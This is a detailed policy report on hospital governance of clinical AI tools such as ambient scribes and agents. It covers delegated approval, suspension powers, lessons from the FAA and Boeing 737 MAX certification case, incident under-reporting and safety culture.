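The scope of an approval is hard to fix when the tool is a language model. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that these products may introduce new functions unintentionally, and that users can prompt them to do things outside their intended purpose. For example, a doctor whose department approved a scribe for notes could ask it for a likely diagnosis. A delegation should therefore name the permitted tasks as well as the product. Hospitals can adapt the template in the Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), which has checkboxes and spaces for recording whom the policy covers and which uses it allows or prohibits, according to risk.

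The departments' risk ceilings must together fit within the hospital's total. If each of 40 departments may accept one serious error a year, the hospital has accepted up to 40 a year, even though it expected only 26. It could give departments smaller allowances, or require them to ask whoever is responsible for the hospital's total before adding another tool.

A department of ten may have nobody independent of the tool's sponsor. The doctor who proposed the tool may also understand it best, and her colleagues have to work with her every day. NHS England expects trusts to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and the same reasoning supports independent review inside the hospital. Borrowing a reviewer from another department takes little effort, particularly if the two departments do it for each other, although they might then be lenient about each other's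 projects.

Expiry dates prevent a pilot from becoming permanent by default. NHS England limits pilots of AI scribes to four months and doesn't let trusts use a pilot to bypass its requirements.

### Who may suspend a tool at once

More people should be able to suspend a tool than to approve one, because a delay in suspending it can expose more patients to the same fault. Whoever suspends a tool shouldn't need the approver's agreement.

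If a doctor finds on a Friday evening that an AI scribe has invented doses in one clinic, she can stop using it there. She can't easily judge whether the fault affects the other 39 departments, and she may not have the access to switch it off for them. An on-call safety lead with that access could suspend it everywhere until Monday. Whoever accepted the total risk should decide whether to restart it. The department that chose the scribe shouldn't be able to, because it may see only its own small share of the harm.

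Software can do some of this automatically. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) sets out a monitoring routine that compares a model's results with a baseline daily or weekly. If a result drifts too far, the routine opens an incident and notifies the data scientists, the product team and the tool's clinical owner. If the drift breaches a safety limit, the routine also restores an earlier version or puts the tool in "shadow mode", where it keeps running but no longer influences care.

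An automatic stop suits a scribe better than a deterioration alert, which could go into shadow mode at 3 a.m. and leave nurses waiting for warnings that won't come. The hospital might restore the previous version of the alert automatically but let only a person switch it off, after telling the wards to check patients more often. Automatic controls also can't react to errors that nobody has measured yet, so staff still need the power to stop a tool when they suspect a problem.

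### What happened when the FAA delegated to Boeing

Delegation is hardest to get right when the people with authority to approve something benefit from approving it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies that American airliner designs meet its safety rules, but it delegates part of this work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress requires. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check the company's designs and systems on the FAA's behalf.

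Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor fed wrong readings to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In a 2020 report on the committee's inquiry, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and stay on schedule.

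The FAA would have scrutinised MCAS more closely if Boeing had classified it as safety-critical, but Boeing had not. In 2016 one of the authorised representatives raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. He didn't tell the FAA, and Boeing didn't make adequate design changes. Boeing also expected pilots to cope with any malfunction. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing withheld this finding from the FAA, though no rule required the company to share it.

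The Department of Transportation's independent inspector general published an audit in February 2021. The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA had no system to focus its oversight on the greatest risks, and Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure that its representatives were independent enough. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, told reporters that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe" (Good Morning America).

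A later Senate Commerce Committee report, based on whistleblowers' accounts, gives an example of a lack of independence. An engineer named Kucera had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. He thought this was improper. A hospital that asks a scribe's sponsor to grade the tool's risks puts that person in much the same position.

FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that a panel of outside experts considered the FAA's delegated certification process effective and opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" it. The FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and a system's designers usually understand it best. Flying had also become very safe under delegated certification. But a good average record doesn't show that delegation works for an unusual new feature when the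 company is in a hurry.

Congress kept the delegation but tightened its terms. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, the FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer chooses for this work. For critical design features, the agency can't delegate its findings until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. The Act also required an expert review. In September 2024 the agency accepted all 53 of the review's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The reviewers found that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. The inspector general's website still lists two of that office's 14 recommendations as open, including one to update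 the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft.

The FAA has also taken delegated authority back. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. A hospital that withdraws a department's authority after a serious failure could restore it in the same gradual way.

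A department that has promised to see 10% more patients with its new AI scribe faces a milder version of the pressure Boeing faced. Someone outside the department should set the scribe's risk level, because a label such as "low risk" can determine how closely anyone reviews it. The hospital should also run its own test of whether doctors catch nine in ten errors, since the department's case for the scribe may depend on that assumption. The person who grades the risk needs a way to reach the central safety team without going through the department head, who may also decide her next promotion.

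### Tools that staff adopt without asking

Even well-written terms have no effect on a tool that nobody submits for approval. In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 American healthcare staff, about half clinicians and half administrators. Forty per cent had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work, nearly 20% had used one, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* puts the share of users at 17% and describes the 40% as people who saw such tools but did not use them. If so, more than half of the respondents had seen or used one.

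Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, an approved reference service that competes with some of these tools, so it benefits when hospitals worry about them. But staff have little reason to exaggerate their own rule-breaking, and some may not have reported it. Half of the respondents cited a need for faster work. Only 9% of the clinicians had actively helped develop AI policy, compared with 30% of the administrators. Only 29% of the clinicians were aware of the main policies, and a ban can't do much if most clinicians don't know about it.

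Mount Sinai's experience is probably the best argument for letting clinicians choose, because its doctors found a useful tool, OpenEvidence, faster than any committee would have. Studies of the app, including one from the Mayo Clinic, have found its answers generally accurate, though not flawless. It links its answers to research articles, so doctors can check them before acting. In March 2026, Mount Sinai announced that it would link to the app from patients' records without giving the company access to patient data. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles made a similar deal in May (Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*).

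But a doctor can judge a tool's answer about a drug without knowing much about the company behind the tool. OpenEvidence shows some users advertisements while it prepares its replies, many of them from drug companies. OpenEvidence says this happens with 5% of questions. A hospital's drug committee, whose members must declare their financial interests, would surely want to discuss those advertisements. Popularity also makes a later review harder, because a committee that rejects a tool used by 3,000 doctors has to take it away from them.

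Scribes are less suitable for private experiments because they record the patient. In a letter of 9 June 2025, NHS England warned that non-compliant scribes were in wide use, Pharmacy Business reported. According to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*, NHS England told trusts and GPs to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't meet its standards. Two months earlier it had encouraged doctors to use AI for note-taking, so some may have thought they were doing what it wanted.

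A hospital could ask staff to declare the AI tools they already use, without penalty, and then sort the tools quickly. Doctors might keep using an app that answers general questions while the committee reviews it, but would have to stop using any app that records patients or receives their data. The hospital would also need to offer a good enough approved AI scribe, or some doctors would secretly go back to their unapproved one.

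### Tools that staff build themselves

Until recently, few nurses or pharmacists could write software. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) reports that Casey Sansale, a product manager at Oracle, said AI could help somebody build an application in a day. Physicians and nurses often know exactly what is wrong with their working day, so some of the applications they build will be very good.

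Suppose a pharmacist on a children's ward builds a dose calculator, and within three days six colleagues are using it. A year later she moves to another hospital, and nobody left on the ward knows that the calculator rounds each child's weight to the nearest kilogram. This rounding hardly matters for a ten-year-old but can change a newborn's dose by more than 10%. The calculator has no vendor or safety document, and because the ward never decided to adopt it, nobody is responsible for retiring it.

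Requiring a full committee review before anyone writes code would mostly lead people to build tools in secret. Judy Molenaar, who runs information security at Surescripts, an American network for electronic prescriptions, prefers specific directions about which models employees may use, for which purposes and in which computing environments. A hospital might let anyone experiment with invented patients but require approval before an application handles a real patient's data or anyone relies on its output for care.

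A department is less well placed to approve software it built than to choose a commercial scribe, because it is both the maker and the buyer. The hospital should at least have someone outside the department test the software. In England, a trust that makes its own health IT also takes on the manufacturer's duties under DCB0129, and a department head is unlikely to know those duties.

### Agents that act in the record

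An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Some can change records or send instructions as well as draft text. Chase Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals' usual safeguards were designed to catch wrong answers and control who may see which data, but don't show how much damage an agent could do. He would grade agents by whether their actions are reversible, whether they touch a live system of record, and how far an action spreads before a person sees it. By that standard, an agent that can read every patient's record may be less dangerous than one with permission to change records.

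Hughes develops AI products and offers no data on incidents. His main examples come from billing, such as a product that reads a patient's record, assigns the treatment codes and creates the insurance claim without anyone retyping it. The military software standard makes a similar distinction when it grades how much control software has. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) also grades hospital AI partly by autonomy. Its most demanding level includes an imaging agent that writes preliminary reports and reorders cases before a radiologist sees them.

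In medicine, an agent's change can affect a patient irreversibly even if it is easy to undo on the screen, so reversibility is not as good a test there as it is for an agent that moves files. Suppose an agent sorts 200 referrals a day and sends one in a hundred to the wrong clinic. If somebody checks the queues every evening, two patients lose a day. If nobody notices for 30 working days, 60 patients are in the wrong queues and the first has lost six weeks. A clerk can move all 60 back in a few minutes, but if that first patient was a woman with a suspicious lump, her assessment has still been delayed by six weeks.

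A hospital should therefore grade an action by how long its effect on the patient can be undone and how soon someone is likely to notice a mistake. Josephson separates four jobs an agent might do with a referral: reading the document, suggesting a destination, putting the case in a queue and updating a record. A department could approve an agent that reads referrals and suggests destinations, and might also approve one that puts cases in a queue its own staff clear the same day. An agent that changes the shared record or another department's queue should go to the central committee, and an executive should have to accept the risk of one that orders drugs.

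Hospitals can use human review to slow an agent's progress to greater autonomy, but it takes a lot of work. WellSpan Health, a system of nine hospitals in mostly rural areas and small towns, has an agent that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month without a clinician. The agent only closes gaps in care and monitors safety, and a person reviews every interaction before WellSpan lets it do more. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 4,700 hours a month, or the work of 29 full-time staff. A hospital without enough staff for this could review a random sample and give the agent less to do until the sample is large enough to trust.

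Approval of agents is easier to delegate than approval of scribes in one respect, because a hospital can build an agent's limits into its computer account. With scribes, it can only ask doctors to read every draft. If the agent's account has no permission to order drugs, the agent cannot order them, even if a department head wants it to or a prompt is badly worded. The hospital would have to control those permissions centrally, because a department that can widen its own agent's access can also raise the limit on the risk it may accept.

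## Whether incident reports reveal AI failures

An executive who lets a department choose its own AI scribe can correct a bad choice only if she hears about the results. Hospitals rely heavily on incident reports, which staff fill in when something goes wrong or nearly does, to provide this information. If no reports arrive, the executive can't tell whether the department chose well or nobody is reporting mistakes. She may delegate more authority because she hears of no problems.

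### From a wrong dose to a suspended tool

Suppose the imaginary hospital's AI scribe again writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg and the doctor signs the note. Many steps have to go right before the hospital suspends the scribe because of this error.

| Step | What has to happen | How the report gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A pharmacist sees 50 mg for a patient who has always taken 5 | Some patients do take 50 mg, so nobody looks twice |
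| Trace | She finds out that a scribe drafted the note | The doctor's name is on it, so it looks like the doctor's slip |
| Report | She fills in a form | She has already phoned the doctor and corrected the prescription |
| Triage | Safety staff pass the form to someone who knows the scribe | They file it as a prescribing error with no harm, and close it |
| Investigate | A reviewer compares the draft with the recording | The hospital has deleted the recording |
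| Combine | Whoever is responsible for the scribe's total risk sees all such reports together | Each department keeps its own |
| Decide | That person, or the on-call safety lead, suspends the scribe | Two reports in a year look like bad luck |

Most of these losses involve no misconduct. By the third step, the patient is safe and the pharmacist has other work waiting. Staff also have to triage reports quickly. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) gives a rate of 32 reports per 1,000 patient days for Pennsylvania's hospitals. At that rate, staff at a full 500-bed hospital would file 16 reports a day, and one about a wrong dose that never reached the patient would not be a high priority.

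### One report for every ten errors

The first three steps determine how many reports a hospital should expect:

**expected reports = uses × error rate × chance of noticing × chance of tracing × chance of reporting**

Each probability applies only to the errors that passed the previous step. In the earlier example, the hospital's clinicians sign 1,320,000 AI-drafted notes a year and miss about 26 serious errors. Suppose somebody later notices half of those errors, traces 40% of the noticed ones to the scribe, and reports half of the traced ones. Then one in ten of the missed errors (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1) leads to a report that names the scribe.

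The whole hospital then gets about 2.6 reports a year. Each of its 40 departments gets one every 15 years on average, so a department head could easily never see one.

Even the person who sees every report would struggle to learn much from 2.6 a year. About one year in 14 would have none by chance. If an update doubled the error rate, the expected number would rise to 5.3, but a year with no such change would still have about a one-in-eight chance of five or more reports.

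She also can't multiply the number of reports by ten to estimate the number of errors, because nobody knows the three chances very well. One report stands for about three errors if each chance is 0.7, but 37 if each is 0.3.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how little a quiet year proves. If something hasn't happened in a number of independent tries, 3 divided by that number is roughly the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence. (A higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.)

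A department that writes 33,000 notes and receives no reports can rule out a reported error rate above about 1 in 11,000 notes. But only one error in ten leads to a report, so it can rule out only true error rates above about 1 in 1,100. At that rate, ten clinicians would miss 30 serious errors a year, about 45 times as many as the hospital expected when it accepted the risk.

If the whole hospital had no reports for a year, it could rule out rates above about 1 in 44,000. That is a strong reason to send every report about a tool to one person.

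### How much harm hospitals capture

The three chances are invented, but hospitals do miss a great deal of harm. The inspector general's office (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), an independent watchdog, identified harm to Medicare patients and then asked their hospitals whether they knew about it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports the results, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* has the detailed figures.

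In 2023, hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events among patients who had left their care in October 2018. They had captured 94 of the events (35%) in a reporting or surveillance system and missed 49%. For the other 16%, it was unclear whether they had captured the event. The hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

The most common reason staff gave for not reporting an event was that they hadn't considered it harm (46% of missed events). For another 18%, recording that kind of event wasn't standard practice at the hospital. Both reasons would apply to a dose that an AI tool invents and a pharmacist corrects, since the patient comes to no harm and few hospitals have a standard practice for recording AI errors.

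Hospitals often don't act on the harm events they capture. The inspector general had enough information to assess how hospitals responded to 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those and made changes after 11. If the 48 were typical of captured events, hospitals made changes after about 8% of all harm events.

Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) argues that staff stay silent less out of fear than because they have learned that nothing will change. The study didn't measure what staff felt, but 11 changes in 48 events would discourage most people.

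Hospitals may now capture more patient harm than they used to. HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the capture rate at 14% in 2012. But that figure covered only incident reporting systems, whereas the newer one includes other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often found the 94 events captured in the newer study by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), so they may have become better at looking for harm without staff reporting much more of it.

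Hospitals report even fewer events externally. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, and they reported five. A regulator who relies on such reports to identify problems with an AI tool is therefore likely to learn of them late.

### 180,000 reports and no mention of AI

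The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national system of hospitals for American veterans. Its inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes a search for mentions of AI that found none in the VA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year.

A lack of AI doesn't explain this. The VA gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patients' information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. An online group for discussing VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal app, and 79 of them were clinical, mostly for writing notes. VA OIG also cites a study that found a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation. The researchers classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could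 affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

Some of this probably contributed to at least one incident. But the chance of tracing an error to AI was probably close to zero, so almost no errors would be reported as AI failures, however careful the staff were. The reporting form had no category for AI, and patient records didn't show when AI had written a note. The AI lead at the VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the tool's part in it.

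The VA had also delegated the risk. One of its AI leaders said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The VA treated its AI scribe, still in a pilot, as a high-impact tool that needed testing before use and monitoring afterwards. It didn't apply those safeguards to the chat tools, although staff used the chat tools for much the same work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility.

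That comparison is weak because, as the inspectors pointed out, a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text. The AI leader had some support from a White House budget office memorandum that told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, but the memorandum also requires precautions in proportion to the risk. Individual doctors and nurses ended up managing the risk, and nobody above them could see how they were managing it.

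The patient safety centre asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. In a preliminary warning in January, VA OIG (2026) reported that the VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The VA then gave patient safety staff a place on a committee that assesses AI, and planned a new category on the form and a campaign to teach staff to recognise AI-related events. It expects to finish responding to the inspectors' three recommendations by April 2027. The new category should help when staff know that AI was involved, but they often won't know unless the record also labels AI-written text.

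### State and national reporting systems

Pennsylvania has one of the world's largest databases of patient safety reports and received 326,672 new ones in 2025. The Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that runs the database, searched a limited sample for reports involving AI. In its *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), most of these reports described AI preventing or detecting a problem, such as an abnormality on a scan that a person had missed. Very few named AI as a cause. In one kind of case, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one.

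Incident reports don't establish that AI prevents more harm than it causes. A radiologist can tell when software has caught her error, but someone who follows a bad recommendation may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever. The agency thinks some AI events may go undetected, partly because staff don't always know that a device uses AI. It now asks them to write "AI" and the product's name in the description.

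England's national system is larger still, with 829,300 events recorded for January to March 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety event data quarterly publication*. But RLDatix's *AI and Patient Safety* reports that the system files AI incidents only as generic "IT issues". RLDatix sells incident reporting software, so it has an interest in finding fault. If that report is right, a dose invented by an AI tool could be filed in the same category as a broken printer.

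Britain also has the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems with medicines and medical devices to the regulator, the MHRA. *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson of evidence to the national commission on regulating AI, reports that many clinicians don't know the scheme covers AI devices. The MHRA does not regulate products as medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, according to guidance quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A doctor who knows about the scheme could therefore reasonably think that it doesn't cover her AI scribe's mistakes.

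The National Commission recommended improving the scheme. England's health safety investigator has opened an investigation into the use of AI scribes in hospitals without waiting for reports to accumulate (HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026)).

### What the FDA's database holds

For AI that does count as a medical device, the main American source is a public FDA database of reports from manufacturers, hospitals and others. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app, account for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues warn that these counts don't show that those two products are dangerous, since their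 makers may be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often people use each device.

The reports also leave out a lot, usually more than reports on devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

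Location matters for AI because a tool may work in one hospital and fail in another with different patients. The date helps show which version was running. Reporters must also choose between malfunction, injury and death, which don't fit some AI failures well. For example, an alert that misses more cases in one ethnic group than another hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense. In each of the two reports classed as deaths, the family had either said the device wasn't responsible or given no sign that it was.

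Near misses seem especially scarce in incident reports. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Since near misses generally happen more often than harm, people probably don't report most of them.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, provide a rough test of whether silence means safety. They searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices, and found nothing about 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 were among the 826. So for about half the recalled devices, neither source held a report that the researchers could match to the product. (They matched by name, so they may have missed some.)

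Reports were still informative when they existed. Manufacturers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with fewer than 3% of the devices that appeared in neither. A hospital should take a report about its AI tool seriously, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that the tool is safe.

### Flags and expert reviewers

The simplest remedy is a box on the incident form for staff to tick if AI may have been involved. Duke Health in North Carolina has added one. It also has a separate inbox for lesser complaints, such as a tool that is awkward to use, and dashboards that count problems, including near misses, by tool, place and severity. The dashboards adjust the counts for scale, because a tool used on every ward will collect more complaints than one used in a single clinic.

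Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors research at MedStar Health, says his organisation has a similar mechanism and calls it "a weak solution" (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026). Staff may blame an incident on something other than AI and so not tick the box. In MedStar's own evaluations, AI scribes made several errors in each consultation, mostly by leaving out or adding information, but the reporting systems record very few AI errors by comparison.

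A hospital can rely less on the box if someone who understands AI reviews reports that don't mention AI. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a version of the morbidity and mortality conference, where doctors discuss cases that went badly. The meetings would cover near misses, staff use of unapproved AI tools, and cases where AI's part is "uncertain but plausible". Under that rule, the pharmacist wouldn't have to prove that the scribe wrote 50 mg before anyone investigated.

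An expert can't read 16 reports a day on top of another job, so the hospital would need a way to choose which ones the expert reads. It could automatically attach a list of the AI tools used in the patient's care to every incident report. If this raised the chance of tracing a noticed error to the scribe from 0.4 to 0.8, reports about the imaginary hospital's scribe would double to 5.3 a year, and staff would have no extra work.

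### A button for the errors doctors catch

Joyce and colleagues suggest giving users a "thumbs up/thumbs down" button to flag output that looks wrong. Pressing it takes a second, and the software can attach the draft and the version number so that nobody has to trace the error afterwards.

The button is useful mainly because it collects errors that doctors catch before signing. At the earlier rates, the hospital's drafts contain 2,640 wrong doses a year, and doctors correct nine in ten of them. If doctors press the button for only one in 20 of these corrections, the hospital gets about 119 reports a year, roughly 45 times as many as it gets about serious errors that slip through. That is enough for the hospital to notice fairly quickly if an update has made the scribe worse.

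If doctors can press a button to flag a problem in an AI scribe's draft, the number of presses could fall because the scribe has improved or because doctors have stopped reading the drafts. The second would be much more dangerous, but both would look the same on a dashboard. Doctors may also press the button as readily for a clumsy sentence as for a wrong dose.

### Sampling the output

Finding errors that nobody notices requires deliberate checks. Suppose reviewers at the imaginary hospital compare 1,500 randomly chosen drafts a year with the recordings. At ten minutes each, this takes 250 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's time. They should find about three wrong doses. If they found nine, the scribe would almost certainly have got worse.

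Sampling signed notes is much less useful for rare errors. Only one signed note in 50,000 contains a serious error that the doctor missed, so reviewers would have to read 150,000 notes to find three. The hospital can instead measure separately how often the scribe is wrong, by sampling drafts, and how often doctors catch errors, by testing them with planted ones.

The second measurement may matter more. Ratwani described a simulation in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, and 75% of them missed an error in the draft. Notes may be easier to check than messages. But if the imaginary hospital's doctors missed 75% of wrong doses rather than 10%, it would have about 200 serious errors a year instead of the expected 26. At one report for every ten errors, the hospital would receive 20 reports, and an executive who took them at face value would still think the scribe was performing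 well.

For a deterioration alert, reviewers can start by listing every patient who went unexpectedly to intensive care and checking whether the alert had fired beforehand. The HHS figures suggest that this kind of record review finds a lot of harm that staff don't report.

A hospital can also send test signals. The Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse in Pennsylvania who realised that her pager wasn't receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She sent a test page, then tested her colleagues' pagers and found that none of them worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed, because a failed pager is silent and so is a working one when there are no alarms. An AI deterioration alert could fail in the same way, though this fault wasn't in an AI tool.

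Sampling takes time, and it also requires the hospital to keep recordings of private conversations long enough for reviewers to use them, which patients may object to. Joyce and colleagues mention using AI to check AI, which would let a hospital examine every note cheaply. But a second model might mistranscribe the same accents as the first, so people would still need to check some of its work.

Incident reports also remain necessary because reviewers tend to find the kinds of error they planned to look for. One nurse's report might reveal that the AI scribe sometimes puts one patient's history into another's note, which a check of sampled drug doses would miss.

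### What pilots have that hospital staff lack

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United had warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly because of that crash. The FAA funds it but NASA runs it, so pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to an agency that can't discipline them. NASA's analysts read the reports, may phone the reporter for details, and then remove everything that identifies the person. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

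The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they involve accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally, if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

Hospitals already file many incident reports. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year for all of American aviation, while Pennsylvania alone receives three times as many about patients. A 2005 federal law also gives American hospitals some confidentiality when they share safety information through bodies called patient safety organisations.

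A nurse's report usually goes first to her employer, which chose the tool and may employ the person who made the mistake. She gets nothing like the waiver pilots get for reporting, and fear of blame may keep her quiet. There is also no single national center where analysts who understand clinical AI read reports from every hospital that uses the same product.

That last gap may matter most for AI, because many hospitals run the same software. If 20 hospitals like the imaginary one shared their reports about the same scribe, they would have about 53 a year in total. A doubling to 106 would be obvious, while a rise from 2.6 to 5.3 at one hospital would not be. Joyce and colleagues describe several networks through which hospitals already share their experience with AI, and suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for hospitals that share safety information. Without it, a hospital might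 worry that a patient will use a frank report about its scribe in a lawsuit.

A NASA-style system would solve only part of the problem. A pilot who descends too early usually finds out within minutes, but a doctor who signs for an invented dose may never learn of it. Protecting staff who report would mainly raise the last of the three chances, the chance of reporting. Even if it rose from 0.5 to 1, the imaginary hospital would get 5.3 reports a year for its 26 serious errors, because staff would still miss half of them and blame most of the rest on something else. Airline crews also miss some errors, and many airlines routinely analyse data from ordinary flights to find unsafe approaches that no pilot reported.

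## The safety culture that delegation needs

A doctor who finds an invented dose in her AI scribe's draft will report it only if she thinks somebody will act on the report and nobody will blame her for it. An executive who lets departments run their own tools relies on thousands of such small choices, almost none of which she sees. The shared attitudes and habits behind those choices are usually called safety culture. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) includes in the term both how people try to prevent harm and how they behave after harm has happened.

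### What staff and managers report

Hospitals measure safety culture with questionnaires, which capture what staff notice and are willing to write down. Questionnaires may miss habits so familiar that nobody thinks to mention them.

The best-known American questionnaire comes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal agency. Staff agree or disagree with statements such as "In this unit, staff feel like their mistakes are held against them". The score is the percentage of staff whose answer reflects well on the hospital, so a neutral answer lowers it as much as an unfavorable one.

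AHRQ's latest hospital safety culture report, from 2024, covers 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. More than 80% said that staff worked together as an effective team, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders. But only 64% gave favourable answers about how their unit responds to errors, and only 55% about staffing. The hospitals volunteer their data and don't represent all American hospitals, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*.

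Averages like these hide a gap between managers and everyone else. AHRQ's *2022 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report Appendixes* (2022) break down the previous round by job, and the table shows the percentage of favourable answers:

| Subject | Managers | Nurses | Doctors | Care aides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit responds fairly to errors and learns from them | 82% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Staff speak up when someone senior does something unsafe | 83% | 71% | 70% | 71% |
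| Senior people are open to safety concerns | 90% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Staff report mistakes caught before they reach the patient | 72% | 62% | 56% | 70% |
| The manager doesn't want shortcuts at busy times | 89% | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| The unit has enough staff | 55% | 42% | 45% | 35% |

(Managers include senior executives, and doctors include physician assistants.)

An executive who wants to know whether a department is ready for more authority would do better to ask its nurses than its manager. She will probably ask the manager, but managers as a group have the most favorable view. Vikan and colleagues found several studies in which front-line staff's scores tracked harm more closely than managers' scores did.

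The 56% figure for doctors is especially worrying when hospitals use AI scribes. When a doctor corrects a wrong dose in a scribe's note before signing it, the mistake has been caught before it reaches the patient, and doctors are the group least likely to say that their unit reports such mistakes.

Staff in England give similar answers. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that in the latest NHS staff survey, 86% said their organisation encourages them to report errors, but 41% couldn't say that it treats people involved in errors fairly. While 71% felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, only 55% were confident that anyone would address them.

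They may have reason to doubt it. Press Ganey, which sells incident reporting software, found in its *State of Healthcare Safety 2026* that only 8% of safety reports included any documented feedback. Night staff were also 12% less likely than day staff to feel that mistakes lead to learning rather than blame. A deterioration alert runs all night, when few managers are present to hear about problems with it.

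Safety culture varies most between units of the same hospital, so a good hospital average is weak evidence about the department that wants to choose its own tool. But the department may be too small for a reliable survey score of its own. If 64% of staff in general would answer favourably, a survey of ten people could easily produce a result anywhere from 40% to 90% by chance. For a department of that size, someone from outside it should interview the nurses about its safety culture.

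### Sorting error from recklessness

Apart from staffing, some of the lowest scores above concern what happens after a mistake. Many hospitals have tried to improve matters with a just culture policy, which separates honest error from reckless conduct. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out the common version in 2001. It sorts conduct into three kinds, and the same 50 mg dose could reach a patient's record through any of them:

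- **Human error:** the doctor reads the draft and overlooks the extra zero. The hospital supports her and makes the slip harder to repeat, perhaps by having the software highlight every dose.
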